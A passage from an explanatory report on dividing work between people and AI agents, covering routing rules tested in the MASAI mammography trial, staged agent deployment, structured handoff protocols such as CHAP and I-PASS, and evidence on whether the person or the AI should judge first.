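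The experts in that test were simulated, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the experts' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. In a simpler image task, they replayed the real answers of three people. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be chance. In the simulated version of that task, most of the benefit came from accounting for the usual pattern of fatigue over a session, since withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. A company might therefore get much of the gain by tracking only how long each person has been working.

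Under the cost rule, if Alice's error rate rises from 4 to 12 per cent in the afternoon, the threshold for a $120 mistake rises from 6.5 to 14.5 per cent. She would get fewer cases when she is tired, which is sensible if the agent's scores are reliable. But if the agent is also doing badly that day, its mistakes are less likely to be noticed. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also warn that employers could monitor staff using the records of who was right. A break for Alice, or a second reviewer after lunch, would avoid both problems.

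All these methods need cases with known right answers. X-rays have them, at least approximately, but there's no right answer to how generous a goodwill credit should be. Alice's overrides can't serve as right answers, because each is only her opinion.

### A routing rule tested in breast screening

The best test of a routing rule in real use comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule. An AI system gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the group.

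Their paper covers the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. It adds the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
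|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse. It narrowly succeeded, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis,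 the finding of cancers that would never have caused harm.

The trial tested routing together with two other features, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to finding the extra cancers. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists could see the scores.

Under the rule, at least one radiologist still read every examination, and radiologists made the final decision. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1 per cent or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. MASAI is therefore good evidence for replacing a second reader with an AI score in low-risk cases, but not for removing the only reader, which the last line of CHAP's example rule does.

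Unlike a confidence threshold, MASAI's cut-off lets a clinic predict how many second readings it will need, because the makers set the scores so that roughly a tenth of examinations would fall on each level. The scores have to rank riskier examinations higher, but they don't have to be accurate probabilities. A refund desk could likewise send Alice the riskiest tenth of drafts each day. This suits a reviewer with limited time, but she would get the same number of cases on a day when the agent made twice as many mistakes.

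### Shadow, trial and production

A new agent has no record from which to estimate p, so CHAP's `modes` profile provides three stages. In shadow mode, the system only records the agent's output, and Alice handles the refunds as before. In trial mode, the output can reach customers, but a person reviews every result. In production, the company's routing rule determines which results a person reviews.

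Shahid and colleagues suggest a test for moving an agent up a stage, using evidence recorded by CHAP and thresholds set by the company. The agent must have handled a minimum number of tasks with no critical incidents or policy violations. Its override and rejection rates must be below set limits, and its abstention rate must fall within an expected range. The range has a lower limit because an agent that almost never abstains may be guessing in cases it should pass to a person. People in named roles must then sign off. Shahid and colleagues also recommend looking at speed, cost and whether performance holds up across shifts, teams and types of data.

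The minimum number of tasks matters because an agent that handles 300 cases without a critical incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a desk with 1,000 refunds a week could expect ten critical incidents a week.

Shadow mode should give better evidence than trial mode about whether the agent agrees with Alice, provided she can't see its draft. In trial mode, drafts that she approves without reading would count as agreement. But shadow mode can't show how customers react to the agent's letters, so the company needs both stages. When Alice and the agent disagree in shadow mode, somebody has to find out which of them was wrong.

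The suggested test counts evidence separately for each version of the agent, so a new version starts with no tasks and fails the minimum until it has built up its own record. Even a routine update can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography system on the same kind of ten-point scale. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5 per cent. The newer version was better by this measure, but a clinic that switched to it and kept the old cut-off would have changed which women got a second reader.

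A new model can shift a refund agent's scores in the same way, so more drafts pass the 0.85 cut-off without review. The company can shorten the new test by running the new version in shadow mode on last month's cases, since it already has Alice's decisions on them. The company also needs to know when the model has changed. If a supplier replaces the model but keeps the agent's old version label, the log will combine the records of two agents.

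### Dividing the work within a case

The rules so far route whole cases, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, a November 2026 proposal by Huang, Xiao and Wang, divides up the work inside a case. It separates four stages of an accounting task and two kinds of work. Information-intensive work has criteria that are already fixed and a result that someone can check by tracing or recalculating it. Evaluative work requires someone to choose between defensible assumptions or decide whether a source is credible.

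| Stage | Information-intensive work | Evaluative work |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | AI helps extract it, and a person checks that it is complete | Person leads |
| Analysis | AI leads, and a person verifies | AI offers candidates, and a person selects and defends one |
| Judgment | AI prepares an analysis, and a person gives the opinion | Person leads, and AI challenges the reasoning |
| Communication | AI drafts, and a person sets the tone and signs | Person leads, and AI helps with format and citations |

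For example, calculating expected losses on a loan portfolio from approved assumptions is information-intensive. Deciding whether to adjust the result because managers dispute the economic forecast is evaluative. If one request includes both, the accountant should split it. If the parts can't be separated, the AI may not complete the work unconditionally.

In the protocol that accompanies the matrix, the accountant records an estimate, sees the AI's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and documents a conclusion.

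At the refund desk, the agent would look up the delivery date. Alice would decide whether the customer's photograph shows damage from transit, even though that decision is part of gathering the evidence. A rule based on confidence might leave the decision to the agent if the agent's score was high enough. The matrix works without calibrated scores, but it doesn't take the stakes into account, so Alice would have to examine the photograph as carefully for a $5 credit as for a $100 one.

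Huang and colleagues have not tested the proposal on practising accountants, and they call the entries in the matrix "untested allocation hypotheses". They did test whether two people would classify 20 invented cases in the same way. The two agreed on the stage in all 20 cases and on the type of demand in 18, but both settled on one of the two demands in only 12. Since unresolved cases go to a checkpoint led by a person, the scheme may delegate less work in practice than the matrix suggests.

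## Handoffs: transferring unfinished work

A routing rule determines who starts a case, but someone else may have to finish it. For example, Alice's shift ends at six, or the company switches to a new version of the agent mid-afternoon.

Shahid and colleagues sketch a handoff without a protocol. At three in the morning, a shift lead in Europe takes over a support desk from colleagues in Asia. The night's events are in a 200-message chat thread. A pinned note in the thread points to one ticket system, whose tickets refer to another. The lead needs twenty minutes to work out where things stand.

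### Who is responsible afterwards

Handoff, delegation and escalation all pass work to somebody else. They differ in who has to answer for it afterwards.

| Transfer | In the refund case | Who is responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Alice goes home and Dan takes the case | Dan |
| Delegation | Alice asks an agent to find out whether the courier logged any damage | The agent for the inquiry, and Alice still for the refund |
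| Escalation | Alice passes a suspected fraud to a specialist | The specialist for the decision, while company policy settles who keeps the rest of the case |

Escalation causes the most confusion. If the specialist decides the claim is honest, someone still has to write to the customer, but Alice may think the case is no longer hers.

A handoff transfers responsibility for the work but not the sender's authority. If Alice hands a case involving a $90 credit to a trainee who may grant only up to $60, the trainee owns the case but can't approve the credit.

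The standards also use these words differently. In WS-HumanTask, "delegating" a task makes another person its owner, which is a handoff in the table above. An "escalation" there is whatever the software does when a task misses a deadline, even if it only sends a reminder. A company that connected two systems by matching their vocabulary could easily lose track of who was responsible for a task.

### What the message has to contain

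In CHAP's example of a shift change, the handoff includes a summary of each task, its status, the next action, anything blocking it and the policy limits in force. A handoff for work that can move money should also list deadlines and the actions already taken.

| Item | In the refund case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Bob and Carol have approved $120 | Dan reviews the whole case again |
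| Next action | Check whether the payment went through | Dan has to guess, and may guess wrong |
| Open questions | Does the customer want the item collected? | Nobody asks |
| Deadlines | The approval lapses at 18:10 | Dan relies on an approval that has expired |
| Policy limits | Anything above $100 needs two more people | Dan promises $130 on the phone |
| Actions already taken | An agent sent a payment at 17:58 | The customer gets $240 |

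CHAP's sample message puts nearly all of this into a free-text note about three tickets. One ticket is waiting for the customer, another is with the legal team, and the third has a draft reply that nobody should approve because it quotes an outdated shipping policy. A person can read the note in seconds, but a program can't act on it, so the draft's approve button still works. The outgoing lead would do better to reject the draft before leaving.

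A note can also be out of date by the time somebody reads it. Pandey's *Handover* describes a coding agent that audited a version of a program 288 changes behind the current one. Nearly everything it flagged had already been fixed, because the agent had trusted a handoff that nobody had checked. This is a single anecdote, but the same thing could easily happen at the refund desk if Alice writes "waiting for the customer" at 17:50 and the customer replies at 17:55. Each statement therefore needs a timestamp, and the software should show Dan what has changed since then.

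### Declared states in UpFormat

Agents often don't state their status clearly in conversation. *From Black Box to Data Contract* (Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes "I think this might need escalation". The agent may be stuck, or it may have finished and be making a suggestion. Some systems use a second language model to work out which, but that model can be wrong too.

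UpFormat is a protocol from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Every message has a state field with one of six values: `submitted`, `waiting`, `completed`, `failed`, `needsHumanDecision` or `followup`. A `followup` is an optional question with a default, much like CHAP's whisper. The agent's explanation goes in a separate field, and identifiers link each message to the one it answers.

Ordinary program code sets the state based on the language model's structured output. Suppose a model searches for freelancers and its output indicates that it can proceed, with a confidence of 0.45. The code requires at least 0.5, so it sets the state to `needsHumanDecision` even though the output indicated that the model could proceed. If the output doesn't fit the required format, the model must choose one of three outcomes: it has fixed the output, it needs a person, or it can't do the task. The code uses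 that choice to determine the next step.

This should make a handoff much easier to read, since Dan's software can list every case that needs a person without interpreting any prose. The agent can still be inconsistent, however. Rajagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompt may produce 0.45 in one run and 0.52 in another, so an identical case could go to a person in one run but not the other. They report no measurements and leave a comparison with ordinary agent systems for future work.

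### Evidence from hospitals

The best evidence that a fixed structure can help comes from doctors, who hand over their patients at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Doctors in training learned to cover five points for each patient, known as I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

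The study compared six months before the programme with six months after it, at the same time of year. Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors. Two doctors, who didn't know which period an incident came from, then classified it. The results cover 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
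| Harm from care that involved no error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Harm that didn't involve an error hardly changed, as one would expect if the improvement came from better handoffs rather than, say, healthier patients. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

The study had no separate control group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. Error rates didn't improve significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handoffs improved at all of them. Medication errors, which made up almost half of the total, didn't change significantly either. The programme also included a workshop, practice sessions, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so a company that gave Alice the five headings and no training shouldn't expect the same 23 per cent fall in errors.

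Later studies mostly found similar results, but with weaker measures. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports on 32 hospitals, where major handoff-related harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per person per year. The doctors reported these events themselves, in a survey with a 58.6 per cent response rate.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* examined both staff opinions and patients' records. Seventy per cent of the staff who answered its survey thought that communication and safety had improved. But there was no significant difference in readmissions, infections or the other complications studied between the 1,012 patients before the intervention and the 972 after it. A study with groups of this size could have missed a real change in rare complications,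 but the results are a reason not to rely on what staff say about their own handoffs.

Getting people to keep using the structure is also hard. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. Of these results, that one is closest to what a protocol could do, since software can block a handoff with an empty field.

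### Propose, accept, reassign

In CHAP, Alice sends a `handoff.propose` message that lists the tasks and names Dan as the receiver. Dan replies with `handoff.accept`, and the coordinator then reassigns the tasks to him.

Version 0.2 of the draft is less clear about refusal. Shahid and colleagues count three methods in the `handoff` profile but name only these two. The wider vocabulary includes `task.decline`, which Dan could presumably use. He should also have to give a reason, such as having no access to the payment system, so that Alice doesn't propose the case to someone else with the same problem.

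Acceptance would mean more if it included the last step of I-PASS. The protocol could require Dan to state the next action in his own words before the case becomes his. That might take ten seconds, and Alice would notice if he wrote "issue the credit" when he should first check whether it has already been issued.

Shahid and colleagues don't specify who is responsible between proposal and acceptance. Since the coordinator reassigns the task only after Dan accepts, Alice should stay responsible until then. Otherwise she could get rid of a difficult case by proposing it to someone. But if Dan hasn't answered by half past six, Alice will still be responsible while she is on a train. The company therefore needs a time limit, after which the case goes to somebody who has to take it, such as the shift lead on duty.

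When a program using the messaging service Linq asks for a person to take over a chat, the chat's owner becomes `human_pending` until a separate operation accepts the handoff. A manager can then easily see how many chats nobody has picked up. But no specific person owns a chat in this state, so the company still has to decide who answers if the customer writes again before the handoff is accepted.

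A similar problem arises when Alice proposes a handoff to a group. CHAP's sample message goes to `group:emea-shift`, and the sample query for the next morning looks for acceptances from that group. If the group is the sender of the acceptance, the log records that the European shift took the case but not which member did. It would be safer to let Alice propose to a group but require one person to accept.

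### Claim, release, delegate and forward

WS-HumanTask has four operations for moving a task between people. A Ready task is open to its potential owners, and a Reserved task belongs to one of them.

| Operation | Who may use it | State afterwards | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A potential owner | Reserved | Whoever claimed it |
| Release | The current owner | Ready | Nobody, until a potential owner claims it |
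| Delegate | A potential owner, the current owner or an administrator | Reserved | The person named |
| Forward | A potential owner, the current owner or an administrator | Ready | Nobody, until someone claims it |

Forwarding a task also removes the sender from the list of people who may claim it. Release, delegate and forward all keep the attachments, comments and intermediate results, so Dan would receive Alice's half-written letter. If Alice is only going to lunch, she can stop the task instead, which returns it to Reserved and leaves her as the owner.

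None of the operations includes a step where Dan agrees to take the case from Alice. If she delegates it, the case always has an owner, but Dan may become that owner on his day off. If she releases or forwards it, the case has no owner until someone chooses to claim it. CHAP avoids both problems by having Alice propose the transfer and Dan accept it, as long as Alice stays responsible while she waits for his answer.

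Forwarding also requires the task's potential owners to be named individually. If a desk assigns refunds to a group called "refund approvers", as is probably usual, it has to use one of the other operations.

Start deadlines cover tasks that nobody begins. In OASIS's example, nobody has started on an insurance claim after three days. The software sends the potential owners a reminder if the claim is for less than 10,000, and reassigns the task to a man called Alan if it is for 10,000 or more. Missing the deadline doesn't itself change the task's state, but reassignment makes the task Ready, so Alan still has to pick it up.

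The task's history records the owner before and after each event and the person who caused the event. An auditor can therefore find out who, if anyone, owned the refund task at 18:02.

These operations are still useful in practice. IBM added them as an option to its workflow product BAMOE fifteen years after the specification came out, as Joseph (2025) describes in *The new Web Services*.

### When nobody knows what happened

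Okutomi's draft covers handoffs that happen while an agent is still carrying out an action or has stopped responding halfway through, which are harder than handoffs when nothing else is going on. It keeps the assignment, which records who is responsible, separate from the action, which records what the software is doing. For example, releasing Alice from a case doesn't cancel a payment already under way.

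Alice remains responsible for work she delegates, so her assignment stays in the state `ACCEPTED` while the system creates a child assignment in the state `OFFERED`. The system stores the event on her assignment, the offer and the delegation record together, or stores none of them. An outside service must also confirm that the agent's authority lies within Alice's. She doesn't have the power to grant $120, so she can't delegate it.

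The draft has no operation called a handoff, but its states are enough to build one. The system would offer the case to Dan, wait for him to accept, and only then release Alice.

For actions, Okutomi's basic rule is that a timeout alone is not a failure. The draft distinguishes three situations:

| State | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| `WAITING` | The system knows what the action is waiting for | Carol hasn't voted yet |
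| `INDETERMINATE` | Nobody knows whether the action had an effect outside the system | The agent sent the payment but got no receipt |
| `ORPHANED` | The program that was running the action is gone | The agent's server crashed |

UpFormat has no equivalent of `INDETERMINATE`. An agent whose payment timed out would have to choose between `waiting`, `failed` and `needsHumanDecision`, and marking it `failed` could lead someone to pay again.

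If an action might have had an effect, nobody may retry it before reconciliation, which means finding out what happened or making sure that a retry can't repeat the effect. A new agent that takes over the action needs fresh authorisation and a new lease, which is a temporary right to control the action. Each new lease has a higher generation number, and the system that applies the effect must use this number to reject commands issued under older leases. This protects against an agent that was presumed to have failed but starts running again.

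In August 2026, the rules for actions existed only in Okutomi's development code, which wasn't connected to any outside system, such as a payment service. The rules are sensible, but nobody has shown how well they work at a busy desk.

### The shift ends during a payment

Suppose Bob and Carol approve the $120 credit at 17:55, and their approval is valid for fifteen minutes. At 17:58 the second agent sends the payment with the identifier `pay-7719` and lease generation 4. The agent's server crashes before a receipt arrives. Alice's shift ends at 18:00.

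If she tells Dan that the credit has gone out, the customer may never get it. If she tells him that it failed, he may pay a second time. Her handoff should therefore tell him that nobody knows. The last four fields here are illustrative additions to CHAP's message:

```json
{
  "method": "handoff.propose",
  "params": {
    "from": "human:alice@example.org",
    "to": ["human:dan@example.org"],
    "tasks": ["tsk_7719_credit"],
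    "note": "Customer is upset. Please write tonight.",
    "action_taken": "pay-7719, $120, sent 17:58",
    "action_state": "INDETERMINATE",
    "next_action": "Reconcile pay-7719 before any retry",
    "approval_expires": "18:10"
  }
}
```

Dan accepts the handoff at 18:04 and becomes responsible for the case, but he learns nothing new about the payment by accepting. He then has a replacement agent take over the action, with generation 5. From then on, the payment service rejects any command from generation 4. The replacement queries the service about `pay-7719` only after this change takes effect.

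| Answer from the payment service | What Dan does |
|---|---|
| It paid $120 | Records the receipt and writes to the customer |
| It is still processing the payment | Waits and asks again |
| It has no such payment | Has the agent send it again with the same identifier, if the approval is still valid |
| No reply | Leaves the state as unknown and tells the customer that the company is checking |

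The replacement has to take over before it checks whether the payment exists. Suppose it checked first, at 18:05, and found no such payment. The crashed server might restart at 18:06 and send its $120, and the replacement would send another $120 at 18:07. If generation 5 were already in force, the payment service would reject the crashed server's late command.

This protection depends on the payment service checking generation numbers, and an outside bank probably won't check them. If the bank recognises the shared identifier, that can still prevent a second payment. If the bank supports neither, Dan may have to wait for the next day's statement. For a small credit, the company might reasonably prefer the risk of paying twice to another day with an angry customer. But Dan can't make that choice alone, because Bob and Carol approved only $120, and paying twice would make it $240.

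If Dan doesn't accept until 18:20, the approval will have expired. He can still find out what happened to the payment, but he will need two people to approve sending it again, and Bob and Carol may have gone home as well.

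## Who judges first, and how judgments are combined

The $120 credit needs approval from both Bob and Carol because two people are less likely than one to miss a mistake. This works only if Carol examines the case herself. If she approves it only because Bob did, the log shows two approvals even though only Bob has judged the case. The same problem can arise between Alice and the support agent, whose draft is usually on her screen before she has thought about the case.

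A company can arrange the judgments of a person and an AI system in three orders:

| Order | At the refund desk | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Alice sees the agent's $80, then decides | Her decision, which may be partly the agent's |
| Person first | Alice records an amount, sees the agent's $80, then decides | What she thought before and after |
| Separately | Alice and the agent each record an amount without seeing the other's, and a rule or another person combines them | Two opinions, neither influenced by the other |

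CHAP's `review` profile assumes the AI goes first, since Alice can't edit a draft she hasn't seen. The MASAI trial also let radiologists see the AI's score.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the question is whether the courier broke the parcel, and that in past cases the answer was yes half the time. The agent puts the probability at 70 per cent, which is odds of 7 to 3. Alice hasn't seen this estimate and also arrives at 70 per cent. If the two estimates are independent, their odds multiply:

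7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

Odds of 49 to 9 equal a probability of about 84 per cent. If Alice echoed the agent, her answer adds no information and the probability stays at 70 per cent. If she echoes the agent in half the cases and nobody knows which half, the answer they agree on is right about 75 per cent of the time.

The starting odds also matter. Suppose only 10 per cent of similar claims are fraudulent, and Alice and the agent each put the probability of fraud at 30 per cent. If they found separate grounds for suspicion, the combined probability should be higher than their average of 30 per cent. Each has raised the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice to the starting odds gives a probability of 62 per cent.

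Hiding the agent's answer from Alice doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. If both rely on a customer record with the wrong delivery date, they may make the same mistake separately. The probability that they are right when they agree about the broken parcel is then between 70 and 84 per cent.

For a yes-or-no decision, a second opinion may not improve accuracy. Two independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time will agree in 58 per cent of cases, and be right in 84 per cent of those. In the other 42 per cent they disagree, and a coin toss would settle the matter just as well as picking one of them. Overall accuracy is therefore still 70 per cent, but the disagreements show which cases to doubt. If those cases go to a third independent judge, who is also right 70 per cent of the time, overall accuracy rises to 78 per cent.

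This arithmetic is possible only if the record shows who saw what before judging. In the sample log from Shahid and colleagues, the agent completes its draft two entries before Alice's override, but no entry shows when the draft appeared on her screen. A company that wants independent judgments could have the software store Alice's answer before showing her the agent's. It should also hide her answer from the agent, because language models tend to move towards what the previous speaker said.

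### Four experiments in diagnosis

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared these orders in four medical studies. Practitioners diagnosed past cases through online questionnaires. In the MRI and ECG studies, the researchers simulated the AI by supplying answers at an accuracy they chose.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
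| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | Up to 90 |
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI first | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Person first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Separately, with a second person if they disagree | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Both studies that tested whether the AI or the person should answer first found better results when the AI did. This counts against the common advice that people should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the MRI study, radiologists who had already answered improved by only one percentage point after seeing advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment, found that radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, which may explain the small improvement.

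Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of order. The radiologists used each order on a different half of the images, so one half may have been easier. In the ECG study, people were randomly assigned to an order, but each group had only about 20 people. The 54 per cent figure for people working alone comes only from the person-first group, and the AI-first group may already have been better at reading ECGs.

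Cabitza and colleagues simulated the last order in the table from the recorded answers, so nobody worked in that order. The program picked one participant's first answer to a case and compared it with the AI's. If the two matched, that answer was the decision. If they differed, a second participant's answer decided the case. Neither participant saw the AI's answer or the other participant's.

If everyone's mistakes are independent, this order gives the right answer in three situations. The first person and the AI may both be right. The first person may be wrong while the AI and the second person are right. Or the AI may be wrong while both people are right. With the MRI figures, the three probabilities add up to

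0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.76 = 0.87

which matches the simulation. For endoscopy, the same formula predicts 89 per cent, but the simulation gave 85. The likely explanation is that some videos misled several people and the AI at once.

In the ECG study, this order did worse than the AI alone. Without help, the participants were right only 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, so letting a second participant settle each disagreement often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

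Cabitza and colleagues report that the separate order was significantly better than all the others for MRI and endoscopy. However, they calculated its margin of error from the number of simulated cases, so running the simulation for longer would shrink that margin even though only 14 radiologists supplied the MRI answers. The 87 per cent is promising, but a hospital should test it with people who actually work this way.

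They also offer a chart that uses three numbers to choose an order: the people's accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how often people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The chart picked the best order in all four studies, but its estimates for the other orders can be poor. When the person judged first in the ECG study, the formula behind the chart gives an accuracy of 78 per cent, but participants reached only 66 per cent.

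The separate order requires fewer human judgments than person first. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 68 per cent of the MRI cases, so only 32 per cent needed a second reader. That is an average of 1.32 human judgments per case, compared with two for person first, where the same person decides twice.

A refund desk could use the separate order for questions of fact. Alice would look at the photograph and record whether the damage happened in transit before seeing the agent's draft. If her answer differed from the agent's, Dan would get the photograph without being told either answer. This wouldn't work for the wording of the letter, which has no single right answer.

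### Newer evidence on order

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared two ways of using PULSE, a diagnostic agent built on a language model. Some physicians consulted it after making their own diagnosis, and others had it from the start. Those who had it from the start made final diagnoses that followed the AI's less closely but were no less accurate. The 2022 experiment found the reverse. But the first group was five specialists, and the second was three specialists and three residents, so the difference may be due to the physicians rather than to when they saw the AI's diagnosis.

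*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies, and in all of them the doctors judged first. Without a comparison, the studies can't show which order is better, but they do illustrate why researchers like having the person judge first. Researchers can record each doctor's opinion before and after the advice and see whether it changed.

Without that first opinion, growing agreement is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, as a hospital system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard, and either would produce the same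 fall. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of how carefully the radiologists were still checking.

### Are two heads better than the better one?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and found that people and AI working together did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did beat people working alone, so an experiment that doesn't also test the AI alone can make a combination look successful when the AI would have done better by itself.

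The losses came from tasks in which people made decisions, such as classifying images. In tasks where they created something, such as a text, there was an average gain. The difference was statistically significant, but only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain by itself could have been due to chance. At the refund desk, this would favour using the agent to write the letter more than to decide the amount.

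The results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two improved on both when people were better, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Most of the AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than today's, so it is now more common for the AI to outperform people.

Later results mostly fit this pattern. In the endoscopy study, doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's advice were right 80 per cent of the time, while the AI alone was right 82 per cent of the time. The radiologists in Sun and colleagues' study who saw the AI's output did barely better than the AI alone. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, where a recent language model did the checking, human review would have added almost nothing.

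Some results differ from the 2024 average. AI-first MRI reading beat both the radiologists alone and the AI alone, and Sun and colleagues got a much larger gain by choosing which cases a radiologist saw. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular team will perform. A company should test the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together in the order it plans to use, all on the same cases.

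### Exchanging estimates until they agree

In the protocols described so far, each party gives a judgment once or twice. In an agreement protocol, a person and a model exchange estimates in rounds until their estimates are close enough.

The idea goes back to a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same beliefs, see different evidence and update perfectly, and their resulting estimates are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two such people can come close to agreement after a limited number of messages, however complicated their evidence is.

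Real people don't update perfectly, and neither do models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced perfect reasoning with a condition that software can meet. Suppose the agent and Alice discuss whether the courier broke the parcel, and count themselves as agreeing when they are within 0.10 of each other:

| Round | Speaker | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent, from the courier's records | 0.80 |
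| 2 | Alice, from the photograph | 0.40 |
| 3 | Agent | 0.60 |
| 4 | Alice | 0.55 |

They stop after round 4 and later learn what really happened. Neither has to show the other any evidence, which helps if Alice's impression of a photograph is hard to express as data.

The condition, called conversation calibration, is that the courier should be at fault in 60 per cent of the cases in which Alice said 0.40 and the agent then replied 0.60. The same must hold for every other pair of consecutive estimates, whether the agent is replying to Alice or Alice to the agent. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which ignores what the other party said, but much easier to achieve than perfect reasoning, which would take account of the whole conversation.

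If both parties meet the condition over enough cases, then in all but a fraction δ of them they come within ε of each other after at most

1/(ε²δ)

rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.10, that is 1,000 rounds. No reviewer would sit through them, but this is a worst case.

The bound holds because a calibrated reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε lowers the average squared error by at least ε². The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of such replies can occur, and long conversations are rare.

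In another version, Alice doesn't have to give numbers. She and the agent each name the action they prefer, such as a refund or a replacement. They agree once each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. The bound is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the same values of ε and δ. The method also extends to groups, with one member calibrated against each of the others.

Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes almost any model meet its side of the condition, whoever it talks to. The algorithm can't be applied to a person, so it can't ensure that Alice meets her side. It also requires the outcome of each case. A weather forecaster has that the next day, but a refund desk may never find out who broke the parcel.

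### What agreement leaves open

Two parties can agree and still miss what their combined evidence would show. Suppose an order needs correcting if the customer has paid or the parcel has shipped, but not both. Alice can see only payments, and the agent can see only shipments. Each event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, independently of the other. Whatever Alice and the agent see, each estimates a 50 per cent chance that the order needs correcting. They agree as soon as they exchange estimates, but if they had shared what they saw, they would have known whether the order needed correcting.

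*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract version of this example and gives a condition under which the problem doesn't arise. Roughly, whenever the combined evidence predicts better than a constant guess, at least one party's evidence must do so alone, if only slightly. Under this condition and a stricter form of calibration, the exchange leads to predictions about as good as those of the best model of a chosen type with access to all the evidence. The condition fails in the example because neither party can beat a constant guess alone. A protocol should therefore let people and agents attach facts to their estimates, even if the estimates alone are enough to reach agreement.

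Yes-or-no messages lose even more information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses an artificial task in which two agents hold alternate pieces of evidence. In one case, the first agent's evidence makes "yes" 70 per cent likely. The second agent's evidence lowers this to 55 per cent, and a second piece from the first agent lowers it to 45, so the right answer is "no". If they exchange only their preferred answers, the second agent still says "yes" at 55 per cent. The first agent never learns that the estimate has fallen, and says "yes" again. With these numbers, the agents end up with the wrong answer in a quarter of cases.

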